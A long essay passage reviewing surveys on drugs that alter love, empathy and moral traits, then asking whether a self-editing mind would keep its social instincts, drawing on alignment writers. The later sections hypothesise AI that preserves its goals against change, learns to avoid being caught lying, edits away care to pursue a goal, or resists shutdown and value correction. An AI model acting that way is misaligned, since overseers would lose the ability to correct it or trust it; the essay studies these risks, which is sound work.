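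In a second experiment, closer to the drugs in this debate, Strohminger and Nichols asked 209 people to imagine pills that would each permanently remove one trait and leave everything else alone. Participants rated how much each pill would change the person, from 0% (the same person as before) to 100% (completely different). The average rating was 61% for pills that removed moral traits, 52% for other personality traits, 40% for desires and preferences, and 39% for memories.

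Some individual scores are relevant to proposals ethicists have discussed. Losing empathy for people who suffer scored 64%. Losing the ability to recognise loved ones scored 69%, while losing the ability to recognise celebrities scored only 19%, so attachments seem to matter much more than skill at recognising faces. Losing homosexuality scored 58%, about the same as losing one's virtuousness, so these participants presumably would not have considered a drug against same-sex attraction a minor adjustment.

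But a pill that removed psychopathy scored 74%, higher than any of these. Few people would refuse to cure a psychopath on the grounds that he would no longer be himself. So people can welcome a large change to the self, and whether they do probably depends on the direction of the change.

In 2014, George Newman, Paul Bloom and Joshua Knobe reported that the direction of a moral change also affects what people count as the self. People tended to think that someone's "true self" was coming out when the person changed for the better, but were less inclined to think so when the person changed for the worse. On this view, people would be more likely to see the true self in a bully who became gentle than in a gentle man who became a bully.

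Both sets of findings have held up in replications. FORRT's *The essential moral self*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, reports that Feldman and Wong successfully repeated the work of Strohminger and Nichols in 2025. In *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality* (2025), Lee and Feldman repeated two of Newman and colleagues' experiments. According to PCI RR, a service that reviews research plans before studies begin, Lee and Feldman collected no data until reviewers had accepted their plan. They found the same pattern, but weaker. According to FORRT's *Value Judgments and the True Self*, the direction of the change explained about 20% of the remaining variation in people's answers in one version of the test, compared with 39% in the original.

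If people see moral improvement as a return to the true self, the slogan about enabling worked because it described the change as they already saw it. Similarly, Douglas's judge, James, thinks of himself as a fair man, so a drug against racial aversion might seem to restore his true self.

The same habit of thought makes the true self a poor guide in disputed cases. Strohminger and Nichols note that whether people attribute a change to someone's true self depends on what they already think is moral. A rabbi who believes that love between men is wrong might say that a drug had uncovered the student's real nature, while the student's friends might say it had destroyed it. Lee and Feldman also found that people were slightly more likely to attribute a change to the true self if they thought it fitted social norms, with correlations mostly between 0.07 and 0.30.

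### A bully, a pill and a video game

In *Public Attitudes Towards Moral Enhancement. Evidence that Means Matter Morally*, Specker, Schermer and Reiner (2017) tested whether people object to changing a social drive or only to using a drug to do it. They asked Americans to imagine a 13-year-old who bullies another student at school and could join a four-week programme to increase empathy. Some respondents were told the programme involved taking a daily pill, and others that it involved playing a video game every day. The researchers described both as equally safe and effective. To make the pill sound harmless, they said it was "based on the natural hormone oxytocin".

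Of the 384 people who completed the survey, 91 could not remember whether the bully was their own child or someone else's, leaving 293. They answered on scales from 0 to 100, and the video game was far more popular on every question.

| Question | Lead of the video game over the pill, in points |
|---|---|
| Is it a good idea for the bully to take part? | 42 |
| Should the bully have to take part? | 45 |
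| Should children at risk of becoming bullies have to take part? | 27 |
| Should all children have to take part? | 43 |
| Would society be better off if everyone had to take part? | 31 |
| Would you take part yourself? | 39 |

People answered much the same whether they imagined the bully as their own child or someone else's, except that they were about 13 points more favourable to a compulsory pill for someone else's child. Respondents who had been bullies or victims answered much like everyone else, although a third said that bullying had once disrupted their daily lives.

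Specker and colleagues also asked people to explain their answers. The most common objection, in 68 of 202 critical comments, was that drugs are the wrong way to deal with a behavioural problem. In another 36 comments, people called the programme superficial because it treated a symptom or would not last, and in 32 they doubted that it would work. Only 16 comments were about safety. Supporters mostly said the programme was effective or safe.

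So respondents who read about the game accepted the assurance that it was safe and effective, while those who read about the pill often did not. This makes the gap harder to interpret. Specker and colleagues conclude that the means matter morally, but some respondents may have had no moral objection to a pill that worked, and only doubted that this one would. That doubt would have been reasonable, given oxytocin's record in the laboratory.

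Disbelief cannot be the whole explanation. People who wrote about the right response to a bully mentioned teaching most often, in 48 of 153 comments, and punishment in only 8. They seem to have wanted the child to understand what he had done. A pill might make him stop without teaching him why he should, which is close to Harris's objection to changing emotions directly.

The bully's age may have made people more cautious, since many parents dislike giving drugs to children. But adults were also much less willing to take the pill themselves than to play the game. The results suggest that people object less to stronger empathy than to getting it from a drug.

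### A love pill that never fails

Attitudes to love drugs follow a similar pattern. In *Prescription for Love*, Lantian, Boudesseul and Cova (2023) had some participants read about a person who loves their partner less than they did ten years ago and takes a "revolutionary" pill that doctors have tested and found 100% reliable. After a month, the person is in love again and decides to stay. Other participants read about psychological therapy with the same result.

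In the first study, 186 French and Peruvian students rated how morally justified the decision was on a scale from 1 to 7. The pill averaged 2.7 and the therapy 3.6, both below the midpoint. It was unclear from the story whether the partner had agreed beforehand. In the second study, with 693 Americans, Lantian and colleagues specified that the partner consented. They also added a third version in which the person spends more quality time with their partner.

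| Average rating from 1 to 7, unless shown as a percentage | Pill | Therapy | More time together |
|---|---|---|---|
| The decision was morally justified | 4.4 | 4.9 | 5.9 |
| The resulting love is authentic | 3.6 | 4.3 | 5.4 |
| I would have done the same | 3.5 | 4.3 | 5.5 |
| The treatment should be banned | 39% | 27% | Not asked |

Participants also expected the love from the pill to be less intense and less lasting. A statistical analysis suggested that all three doubts, especially the one about authenticity, accounted for part of the pill's lower moral rating. But Lantian and colleagues measured the doubts and the moral ratings at the same time, so they can't tell which came first. Someone might have disapproved of the pill for another reason and called the love fake as a result.

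Surprisingly, more than a quarter of people would ban the therapy. People also saw a larger moral difference between therapy and spending time together than between therapy and the pill. Lantian and colleagues suggest that people are uneasy about any deliberate attempt to engineer love by unusual means. If so, Naar's point that dancing and weekends away also encourage love will not persuade many of them, because they do not see a weekend away as a kind of treatment.

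Savulescu and Earp were unhappy with the pill in this story, because they have always recommended love drugs as a supplement to therapy and never claimed that one would work every time. In *Moral Attitudes Toward Pharmacologically Assisted Couples Therapy* (Buyukbabani, Earp and colleagues, 2024), they and their colleagues gave 288 people in the UK one of three stories. In the first, the pill again worked every time. In the second, it was only fairly reliable and acted as a "nudge" that depended partly on the user's mindset and motivation.

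The third story was about a married couple with two small children who have tried a retreat, talk therapy and romantic holidays. They join a study in which they take a pill during counselling twice in a month. It makes them more open and empathetic for a few hours, and then they have to apply what they have learned at home. Participants thought this couple's decision was more justified than taking the infallible pill, and that the couple's love was more authentic and durable, though no more intense. Participants were also more willing to make the same choice themselves.

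This comparison favors love drugs. The couple want the treatment together, have children to think about and have run out of other options, so participants may have approved of their reasons or their persistence rather than of the drug. Buyukbabani and colleagues acknowledge that the story was also much longer than the others.

The fairly reliable pill is a better comparison because the story was otherwise the same. People approved of it more than the infallible pill, were more willing to allow it and thought the love was more authentic, even though they did not find the story significantly more realistic. Buyukbabani and colleagues think people preferred the less certain drug because it left room for the user's own will. Gordon and colleagues make a similar argument about credit for moral improvement.

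Both studies were about strengthening love. Lantian and colleagues leave drugs that end love for future research, including their use by victims of domestic abuse. Their results may not carry over to those drugs, because a drug that ends love doesn't create any that people could call fake.

### Who would volunteer?

If moral bioenhancement is voluntary, the people who most need it may be the least likely to ask for it. In 2008, Persson and Savulescu gave this as a reason to make it compulsory. Carter suggests that some of these people do not know they are morally deficient, while others know and do not care, or even enjoy it.

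The problem is especially awkward for empathy, because one common reason for wanting to be less callous is feeling bad about the people you hurt, and a callous person feels this less. For example, a commenter on *Improved Cores Unwanted*, a blog post about the survey by Riis and colleagues, ranked their own empathy and kindness "well below average" and had "no desire" to increase either.

One comment is weak evidence, but Sun and Goodwin found that people generally most wanted to improve the traits they were worst at. This link was weaker for moral traits, so people with little compassion were less likely to want more of it than anxious people were to want less anxiety. That supports a mild version of the uptake problem, but it doesn't show that the least compassionate people have the least desire to become more compassionate.

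Some people who pose a danger to others ask for help. The men in the Swedish degarelix trial had called a helpline, and hundreds of violent offenders joined the Australian trial of sertraline. They may have cared about their victims, or they may have been tired of prison, which can be a reason to change even for a person low in empathy.

The philosopher Vojin Rakić thinks moral enhancement should be voluntary, but that the state should give people reasons to choose it by rewarding it with tax cuts, school allowances, retirement benefits and preferential policies. The rewards would also compensate people for the risk that having more empathy might make them easier to manipulate.

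Carter objects that Rakić's offer would be a "taboo trade-off", an exchange of money for something people consider priceless. Offering to pay a friend for their loyalty, for example, would insult them. Since people regard kindness as fundamental to who they are, Carter expects them to respond to the offer with indifference or outrage. They might also wonder what was wrong with the drug, because people take high payments in clinical trials as a sign of risk.

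The survey participants said only that kindness was central to them and that they wouldn't enhance it. Nobody asked them about money, and a person may accept money for something she considers central to her identity, like a musician who accepts a fee for a concert.

Another objection is that rewards put unfair pressure on poor people. Michael Selgelid argues that people who refuse lose the reward, so a large enough reward makes them less free to refuse. Carter thinks the question is unsettled, and cites a study in which a higher payment for joining a clinical trial attracted 37% of wealthier people but only 20% of poorer ones.

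Rakić's proposed rewards, such as a tax cut, appeal even to selfish people, an advantage that neither he nor Carter stresses. They give a callous man a reason to take a drug that would make him kinder, but only while the payments last, unless the drug itself makes him glad of the change.

Carter would prefer to drop the payments and advertise moral enhancement as a way for people to be themselves. This might reassure people who already want to be kinder but fear losing their identity. The commenter on the blog didn't have that fear but still wasn't interested.

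### What people say and what they do

Stated willingness is weak evidence of what people would do. Respondents in these surveys were imagining drugs that do not exist, and they risked nothing by answering. Many were online volunteers paid half a dollar. Even the people who told Sun and colleagues how they wanted to improve morally were describing changes they felt motivated to make. According to PsyPost, the researchers did not ask which changes they were already trying to make.

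Real trials suggest that the error can go either way. The men in the sertraline trial had made a much firmer commitment than someone who agrees on a questionnaire, yet most did not keep taking their tablets regularly. Most of the men who answered after taking degarelix wanted another injection despite its side effects, which a healthy student imagining the loss of his sex drive would probably not predict.

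People also accept changes to their social drives as a side effect of a drug they take for something else, as some patients on SSRIs do. Hardly any of them would accept a pill from a researcher that was meant to make them care less.

### Why people want a motive changed

Many people in the ethics cases would not fit into these surveys, because they were already suffering from a social motive or had acted on it. Their reasons and those in the surveys fall roughly into five groups, and some of the reasons are themselves social drives.

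| Reason | Example | Is the reason social? |
|---|---|---|
| Harm to oneself | A woman longs for a partner who abused her | Not necessarily |
| Harm to others | A man fears that he will abuse a child | Usually |
| Conflict with a commitment | A married person has a crush on someone else | It depends on the commitment |
| Shame before others | A religious student fears that his community will reject him | Yes |
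| Usefulness for another goal | A prisoner accepts a drug to get parole | It depends on the goal |

**Harm to oneself** is the reason defenders of anti-love drugs rely on most, as in the case of Bonnie, whose husband beat her. It also fits the surveys, where people were more eager to reduce their anxiety than to increase their compassion. Someone can want to stop hurting without thinking of anyone else, but the woman in the support group also feared that she would never love again, so she wanted to end one attachment partly to make room for another.

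**Harm to others** is the reason advocates of moral bioenhancement hope will motivate people, though it is less prominent in the surveys. Most participants thought they were already moral, and people who believe that will see little harm to prevent. Someone who does want to change for this reason may be moved by sympathy for a possible victim or by a sense of fairness, like the one that troubles James. Both motives are directed at other people. A man who only wants to stay out of prison may describe his reason in the same words, but he wants to prevent harm to himself.

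**Conflict with a commitment** can be a reason to strengthen or weaken a drive. The couple in the story by Buyukbabani and colleagues want to love each other more because they have children and a shared life. A married person with an unwanted crush wants to feel less for someone else, perhaps for the same reasons. These commitments are social because they concern a spouse and children, but someone could also make a commitment only to herself, such as avoiding romance for a year to finish a novel.

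**Shame before others** motivated at least some of the requests at the yeshivas for drugs against forbidden desires. The wish for approval may push someone to remove a desire his community condemns, but it can also make him reluctant to admit that he lacks a virtue the community admires. He may therefore ask for a drug to suppress his love for a man but not for one to curb his cruelty to his wife.

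**Usefulness for another goal** is the reason Sun and Berman's results support best, and it explains why Rakić wants to offer tax cuts. The person expects to do better with more or less of a motive, without objecting to the motive itself. A car salesman might want more empathy to win customers' confidence, and a manager might want less before making staff redundant. Neither goal has much to do with caring about the customers or the staff. But someone could also want to be more sociable in order to make friends, and that change would serve another social drive.

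People often have several of these reasons at once and may mention only the most respectable one. The Christian man who took naltrexone because he feared for his marriage may have wanted to spare his wife, keep his vows, avoid her anger or stop feeling wretched. Any of these motives would have led him to seek the same treatment.

A person's reason for taking a drug matters if that reason later disappears. A prisoner who took a drug to get parole has no reason to continue once his supervision ends. A father who takes one to control his temper because he loves his children has a reason that should last as long as he loves them. If another drug had first weakened that love, he might never have seen a need to control his temper.

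## Would a mind that can edit itself keep its social instincts?

A mind that can edit itself would probably keep some social instincts and remove others, depending on which of its motives it used to judge the rest. It could change its motives much faster and more precisely than people can, so a great deal would depend on the motives it started with.

Most arguments about minds that can edit themselves come from people who study the risks of future AI. One prediction is that such a mind will protect whatever it wants now, including its social instincts. Another is that a mind like ours would change itself a great deal, in whatever direction it thought admirable.

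### Protecting what one already wants

"Goal preservation" is an agent's tendency to protect its present goals because changing them would make those goals less likely to be met. Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of future AI at Astera, gives a human example in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*. A man desperately wants to prevent nuclear war and is making steady progress on a disarmament project that will take years. Someone offers him a psychedelic drug that would leave him blissfully at peace with the world as it is. He refuses because once he was content, he would not finish the project.

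His reasoning would apply equally to bad goals. Someone who wants an enemy to suffer has the same reason to refuse a drug that would make him forgiving, since the enemy would then get off lightly. If goal preservation alone determined what a self-editing mind kept, it would keep both its compassion and its spite.

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow uses decision theory and finds that even if an agent's basic desires were random, rational choice would be biased towards preserving them. But an agent may have stronger reasons to change them.

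*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) argues that rationality requires agents to take the means to the goals they have, but not to preserve those goals. If the campaigner took the drug, he would stop wanting disarmament, so he would not be neglecting any goal he still had. Southan and colleagues may be right that he would not be irrational, but this doesn't make him more likely to take the drug, because he has to decide while he still wants disarmament, and that desire gives him a reason not to take it.

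Byrnes calls goal preservation a very strong default, but not a certainty, because an agent may have other desires that lead it to accept a change or even seek one. He uses people as his example. They fear brainwashing, and radical teenagers tell their friends to shoot them if they ever turn conservative, but many adults feel that they have grown wiser as their desires changed. Those adults might just be making the best of something they couldn't prevent. The woman in the support group is better evidence, because she wanted to stop longing for her former partner while she still longed for him.

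### Wanting to want something

*6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions* (Byrnes, December 2025) offers an explanation of why people want to change their own desires. Byrnes argues that second-order desires come mostly from what he calls Approval Reward, an innate reward from other people thinking well of us. He believes it works roughly like this:

1. The brain has dozens of built-in rewards. Eating when hungry feels good and pain feels bad, and people learn to want what has felt good.
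2. One of these rewards depends on other people's opinions. If a man is talking to his friend Zoe and she seems pleased with him, he feels good. If she seems displeased, he feels bad.
3. The reward spreads to similar situations, including ones where Zoe is absent and he only imagines what she would think.
4. Zoe can't read his mind, but his own brain can respond to the thoughts in it. He can therefore feel proud or ashamed of a desire that nobody else knows about.
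5. He comes to want the desires that his friends and idols would admire, and to want to be rid of those they would despise.

A person's endorsed desires are the ones he is glad to have, and his unwanted urges are the ones he would rather not have. Many people feel that the two come from different parts of a person. Someone who funds AI safety research told Byrnes that urges come from human nature and desires from "reason". Byrnes thinks that both come from built-in rewards, and that Approval Reward is the main source of endorsed desires while the other rewards produce most of the urges.

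When such a person reflects on their motives, they may start working against the urges, which can greatly change their behaviour. Byrnes expects an AI with Approval Reward to change at least as much, because it would have more ways to modify itself. He writes in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, "Brain surgery is a lot harder than modifying AI code."

He expects much less change in an AI without Approval Reward. Wanting something mainly makes you more likely to get it, so an AI that wants to cure cancer will also want to keep that desire. It has no separate standard that could make the desire seem shameful. Thinking about its motives might make it better at pursuing the cure, but would not give it a reason to stop.

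Such an AI might still want two things that compete for its time, and it could get more of one by deleting its desire for the other. Byrnes tentatively expects it to keep both desires if each extra bit of either thing is worth less to it than the last. Suppose an AI has 100 hours to divide between medicine and music, and values each at the base-10 logarithm of the hours spent on it. An even split is worth log 50 + log 50, or about 3.4. If it deleted most of its love of music, it would then spend 99 hours on medicine and one on music. By its present values, which include music, that outcome is worth only log 99 + log 1, or about 2.0. The AI uses those present values to decide, so it keeps both desires.

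Rewarding an AI for good behaviour would not be enough to make it take pride in behaving well. Byrnes imagines someone secretly pressing a reward button whenever they notice a robot following the rules. He expects the robot to learn to want to be seen following the rules, much as a prisoner who wants parole has a reason to say his urges have gone. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), where ASI means artificial superintelligence, Byrnes argues that ordinary training methods would similarly turn "it's bad to lie" into "it's bad to get caught lying".

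Byrnes writes mainly about brain-like AGI, a hypothetical general AI that learns as the human brain does, driven by built-in rewards. He expects it to have no Approval Reward unless its programmers deliberately include one, and he says nobody yet knows how to do that. Large language models differ because they learn from human writing and so pick up some of the behaviour that Approval Reward produces in people. Byrnes takes no position on whether that behaviour would last as the models became more powerful.

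Even in people, his account leaves room for goal preservation. Someone who hopes to impress a real audience ten years from now has an ordinary goal and a reason to protect it. The desires people endorse also affect whom they admire, and admiring those people strengthens the same desires. So both predictions can be true of one mind, which may protect most of its desires while trying to get rid of the few it is ashamed of.

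### Do people judge their motives this way?

The requests at the yeshivas fit Byrnes's account well. A student who is attracted to men asks a psychiatrist to suppress the attraction because his family and rabbis would be ashamed of him. He does not protect it as the campaigner protects his wish for disarmament.

Research on pride supports part of the account. UC Santa Barbara reports that in a study by Sznycer and colleagues, Japanese participants' pride closely followed what other Japanese people valued, and also followed what people valued in every other country studied. This suggests that pride depends on what other people admire, but not that it produces most second-order desires. It also suggests that different cultures admire many of the same things, which would limit how far the local group can shape a person's endorsed desires. But cultures that agree about most traits can still disagree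 bitterly about a few, such as love between men.

The woman in the support group fits Byrnes's account less well. Her longing for one man was getting in the way of her wish to love someone else, which was reason enough to want it gone, whatever anyone thought of her. She may also have been ashamed of wanting "a terrible person" back, but she had reason to want the longing gone even without shame. Byrnes allows for such cases, since he says only that second-order desires come mostly from Approval Reward. But hers is the standard case for anti-love drugs, and if many people's reasons are like hers, "mostly" may be too strong.

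Her case also suggests why people who ask for help with love seldom ask to lose the ability to love. She needed that ability for the future she wanted. Similarly, someone who worries that a crush threatens their marriage wants to love one person less to keep loving another. But ethicists chose many of these cases because they are sympathetic, and nobody has surveyed how many people would give up love altogether.

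Some people are content to lose a more general social drive. In the comments on Byrnes's *Social drives 2*, an autistic woman says that as a child she screamed and cried while watching a documentary about Hitler. She thinks she gradually suppressed her empathy because it was exhausting and miserable, and she is now "happy to feel much less of it". But she still very strongly wants to be liked.

If she is right about her past, she has lost much of her emotional empathy and kept the wish for approval that Byrnes thinks we use to judge our other motives. This is one person's memory, and she did not set out to edit herself. She also judged the loss afterward, when she had less of the feeling that might have made her regret it.

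The surveys raise a different problem for Byrnes. If people want desires that others admire, and others admire kindness, it is unclear why they put kindness so low on the list of traits they would improve. Most of Sun and Berman's participants thought they were already highly moral. Approval Reward may help explain this, because it feels good to think of oneself as kind whether or not it is true. A self-editing mind that could inspect its motives directly would find it harder to fool itself, but if it found a fault it was ashamed of, it could remove the shame and leave the fault unchanged.

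People often judge their social drives by another social drive, such as the wish for love or approval. This gives them a reason to keep at least some of those drives. But when they judge by the wish for approval, which drives they choose to keep depends largely on what the people around them admire.

### A toy vote

Suppose a self-editing mind has three social drives: care for other people, a wish for their approval, and spite. Before deleting a drive, it estimates how much the deletion would help or harm each thing it currently wants, scoring help as positive and harm as negative. It deletes the drive if the scores add up to more than zero. All the numbers in this example are invented.

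| What the mind considers deleting | Care | Approval | Spite | Another goal | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spite | +2 | +1 | −1 | 0 | +2 | Spite goes |
| Care | −3 | −2 | +1 | 0 | −4 | Care stays |
| Care, with no audience and a goal that care obstructs | −3 | 0 | +1 | +5 | +3 | Care goes |

The care and spite scores follow the logic of goal preservation, so each is negative when the mind considers deleting that drive. The approval score follows Byrnes's account and depends on how the changed mind would look to the people it wants to impress. If the mind deleted spite, fewer people would get hurt, and its friends would admire it for being gentler. They would be horrified if it deleted care, which would also be bad for the people it cares about.

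In the last row, the mind wants to build a dam where thousands of people live, and it no longer cares what anyone thinks of it. Its concern for those people is an obstacle to building the dam, so it deletes that concern.

Losing the audience would not be enough by itself to remove care, because without the dam the total would be −3 + 0 + 1 = −2. The dam would be enough even with an audience, because the total would then be −3 − 2 + 1 + 5 = +1. With these numbers, an audience changes the outcome only when the competing goal is worth more than 2 and no more than 4, so the wish for approval protects care against moderate temptations but not against very strong ones.

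In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes gives an example of caring about others even when nobody will find out. An all-powerful being offers him a small bubble tea for his spouse if he presses a button that destroys a planet of billions of happy, peaceful aliens. They live so far away that nobody will ever know. He would refuse, because just thinking about their suffering would be as unpleasant as stubbing his toe. Byrnes calls the innate reward behind this feeling Sympathy Reward, a reward from other people's happiness.

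A different audience could reverse the first result. Among people who admire harshness towards enemies, deleting spite might score −3 for approval, for a total of 2 − 3 − 1 = −2, so the mind would keep its spite. Byrnes describes how this might happen in the comments on *Social drives 2*. Carol admires Doris, who values honesty. If Carol gets angry with a liar, Doris will conclude that Carol values honesty too, and Carol will enjoy Doris's approval.

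The commenter Byrnes was answering had pointed out that this works only if people already see anger as a sign of what someone values, so approval could keep people punishing each other but could not have started it. Byrnes replied that anger may begin with ordinary conflicts, as when one sister wants pizza and the other wants sushi, and that people then learn what anger usually means. If so, the wish for approval can encourage spite as well as restrain it.

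A mind could also delete its wish for approval. One reader of *6 reasons* reported "a strong urge to cut it out" after reading about this wish, then suspected that the urge also came from wanting to impress people, since trendsetters win admiration by defying other trendsetters. Suppose the mind admires independent people and deletes its wish for approval to be more like them. Later it meets a goal worth 3 that care obstructs. With the wish for approval, the total for deleting care would have been −3 − 2 + 1 + 3 = −1, and the mind would have kept care. Without it, the total is −3 + 0 + 1 + 3 = +1, so the mind deletes care.

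A real mind might not add up its motives in this way, and it could easily misjudge the effect of deleting one. But the order of the edits would matter in any mind that judged each change by the motives it still had.

### Choosing drives for an AI

Byrnes has considered which human social drives programmers should give to a brain-like AGI. *Social drives 1* (2025) sorts four of them by whether the other person is a friend or an enemy and whether that person is thinking about you.

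| | Towards a friend | Towards an enemy |
|---|---|---|
| How the other person feels in general | Sympathy Reward: wanting them to be happy | Schadenfreude Reward: wanting them to suffer |
| How the other person feels about you | Approval Reward: wanting them to like and admire you | Provocation Reward: wanting to pick fights with them |

In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes suggests leaving out the two spiteful rewards by making the AI regard everyone as a friend. Anger can be useful, for example in discouraging cheats, but he thinks an AI could stand up to bullies without wanting them to suffer, by planning ahead and sympathising with their victims.

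His main doubt is technical. In his theory, people sympathise partly by briefly simulating what the other person feels, so an AI that could not feel spite might simulate spiteful people badly. It might need a very small amount of spite, perhaps only during training.

Giving an AI Sympathy Reward alone would also be dangerous. Such an AI would want people to feel as much pleasure and as little displeasure as possible, whatever else they wanted from life. Byrnes imagines it strapping everyone to tables on heroin drips, or killing everyone and filling the universe with matter that does nothing except feel pleasure. He wants Approval Reward to counter this, because it makes people respect each other's preferences and take pride in following social norms. A self-editing mind that kept only its compassion could therefore endanger the people it cared about.

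Byrnes does not know how strong Sympathy Reward should be relative to the other reward. He argues that some strength between having no effect and overwhelming everything else ought to work.

Byrnes also distinguishes two ways a mind can come to take pride in something. Bob may become a proud wine connoisseur because his friends admire people who know about wine. Or he may love drinking wine, come to admire others who love it, and then be proud of being like them. If the second kind of pride is possible, someone who enjoys looking after people could come to admire kindness even in a group that thinks it weak. Byrnes considers this the more promising route for AI, since an AI that took its values from whoever it admired might learn to win approval by deceiving them.

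Even if the AI started with good values, its programmers would have to decide whether to let those values change. Byrnes calls this the "value drift dilemma". If the programmers lock in a value, such as the belief that torture is bad, they rule out moral growth and may leave the AI with a rule that fails in a very different world. If they lock in nothing, they can't predict what the AI will want after radical changes in technology and understanding.

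Byrnes finds both options intuitively unacceptable but leans towards locking in nothing, which is how humanity already lives. He hopes the AI would use its foresight to protect the values it thought important. His plan therefore relies on Approval Reward to help give the AI good values and on something like goal preservation to keep them.

The plan also relies on the AI not editing its own code to undo the design. In a footnote, Byrnes writes that he thinks all his plans would survive self-modification if they worked at all, unless he is "missing something", but adds that he "didn't think about it too carefully". Elsewhere, he imagines a pessimist asking whether such a convoluted plan could withstand an "unprecedented capacity for self-modification". He has no detailed answer, so his notes offer little evidence that an AI would keep the social drives its programmers gave it.

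### Other views of reflection

Some of Byrnes's readers doubt that Approval Reward explains as much as he thinks. He argues, for example, that someone saving up for a car usually feels proud right away, so they are not just making a sacrifice for a later benefit. One commenter on *6 reasons* objects that if the idea can explain this, people can stretch it to explain almost anything, and asks what it predicts that other theories do not.

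One possible test is to study people who have very little Approval Reward, as Byrnes thinks some sociopaths do. If he is right, they should seldom be ashamed of their desires, though they might want to change one for practical reasons. When a reader asked him how such people reflect on what they want, he first replied, "I don't know!" He added in May 2026 that their behaviour makes sense in his model, but nobody in the discussion offers data on which desires sociopaths want to have.

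His wider theory is also changing quickly, so the current version may not last. In June 2026, he added a notice to an earlier essay, *[Valence series] 4. Valence & Liking / Admiring*, telling readers they probably shouldn't bother with it because his understanding of social drives had improved so much.

Another commenter objects that people have many motives besides approval, including curiosity, the enjoyment of beauty, attachment to particular people, and "the desire to be known rather than merely approved of". Byrnes agrees that Approval Reward is only one of many innate drives. The others also seem able to produce second-order desires. The mother with postnatal depression who wishes she felt more for her baby may worry about what people think of her, but she may also want the feeling for the baby's sake.

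A third reader compares Approval Reward with Adam Smith's view, in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments*, that people want to deserve praise and not merely to receive it. In Smith's account, they judge themselves by imagining how an impartial spectator would see them. If a self-editing mind did this, its own group's norms would influence it less. A yeshiva student, for example, could ask what a fair judge would think of his love for another man, whatever his rabbi thought.

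But people may be able to choose their imaginary judge, and they may choose badly. Another commenter, who had been "pathologically selfless", deliberately replaced their imaginary judge with a fictional character. They then began to feel proud of doing things for their own benefit, and the deaths of people they loved hardly affected them. They call the result "a mess" but not a failure. This is only one person's account, but the change it describes comes closer than any drug in these debates to editing the motive people use to judge their other motives.

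An AI without Approval Reward might learn to seek approval anyway. One reader suggests that doing what your community would approve of is a sensible strategy when you can't predict the future, because you don't know whose help you will need. Byrnes replies that a clever agent would also learn when the strategy stops working. For example, he usually wears boots in the snow, but now that he understands the reason for wearing them, he sometimes leaves them at home. Similarly, an agent that was kind only because kindness usually benefits it could stop being kind when it no longer benefits.

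Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, doubts that a safe AI needs human-like motives. He thinks it matters more that the AI refuses certain actions, such as seizing power or resisting shutdown or changes to its values. Its reasons could be quite alien as long as it reliably refused. By the same logic, an AI that firmly refused to edit its motives without permission would keep its social drives, even if those drives were not why it refused.

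Carlsmith acknowledges weaknesses in this approach. An AI with long-term goals might look for the most useful action that its principles did not quite forbid, and people would find it harder to predict what an AI would refuse if its motives were stranger. For instance, a rule against deleting compassion might not stop an AI from redefining who counted as a person.

Carlsmith also observes that humans generally resist having their values modified. Byrnes says people find it normal for their values to change, but he adds that they accept a change only if it seems good by their current standards, so they welcome growth and fear brainwashing. The religious student may see a drug against same-sex attraction as growth, while his gay friends see it as brainwashing. A self-editing mind would need a way to tell growth from brainwashing, and neither Carlsmith nor Byrnes provides one.

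### Where the comparison with people breaks down

Existing drugs are blunt, which gives people good reason to be cautious with them. A man who wanted to stop feeling guilty about one betrayal would have to dull many other feelings too, and might decide against it. A self-editing mind could remove that guilt without changing anything else.

Precise tools would help the woman who wants to get over one man, but they would also make it easier to remove care a little at a time. In the toy vote, deleting all care scored −3 with the care drive. Deleting care for a few inconvenient strangers might score only −0.1, so a minor goal could outweigh it. People seldom want to lose their whole capacity to love, but that doesn't show that a self-editing mind would keep every part of it.

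People who change their motives usually have others around to slow them down. A doctor has to write the prescription, a counsellor can tell an angry man to come back in a month, and friends may notice that he has changed. A self-editing mind might change its motives in seconds without telling anyone. It might not notice the difference itself, just as people who take paracetamol are unlikely to notice if they care slightly less about a stranger's pain. Other people are not always a safeguard, though. At the yeshivas, some supervisors and psychiatrists pushed students to make the change, and an AI's owners could press it to delete a scruple that cost them money.

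People also depend on one another. Byrnes suggests that caring about approval helped our ancestors because they needed allies who wanted them around. A mind far more powerful than everyone else would not need allies.

In his notes, Byrnes argues with himself about whether kindness could survive such an imbalance. On the pessimistic side, he points out that when he is tempted to lie, he pictures someone catching him and feels ashamed, but a sufficiently powerful mind could be certain that nobody would catch it. On the optimistic side, he replies that people also try to live up to Jesus or to a cartoon character, who will never catch them in a lie. He also notices that he worries about lying even when the other person wouldn't much mind, which suggests that he takes pride in being honest and is not just afraid of being found out.

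Byrnes concludes that such motives can survive extreme inequality, but only in a mind with the right design. The optimist's example is Lee Kuan Yew, who had great power in Singapore for 30 years and, in Byrnes's opinion, remained fairly sane and humble. But Lee is only one ruler, and he still depended on other people, so his case is weak evidence about a mind that would depend on nobody.

Finally, a mind that runs as software might be able to copy itself before an edit and go back to the old version if it disliked the result, which a person taking a drug can't do. It could try an edit on a copy, watch how the copy treated people for a year, and discard the edit if the copy became callous.

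This would make careful editing much safer, as long as the original or someone else decided whether to keep the change. The edited copy would be a poor judge because, like someone who has taken an anti-love drug and lost the wish to return, it might see no reason to undo the change.

Copying could also weaken the influence of other people's approval. One reader expected evolution to make AIs moral, as it had made mammals moral. Byrnes replied that AIs could reproduce by instantly making identical adult copies of themselves. A mind that wanted approval could surround itself with thousands of these copies, which would share its values and be unlikely to object to what it did.
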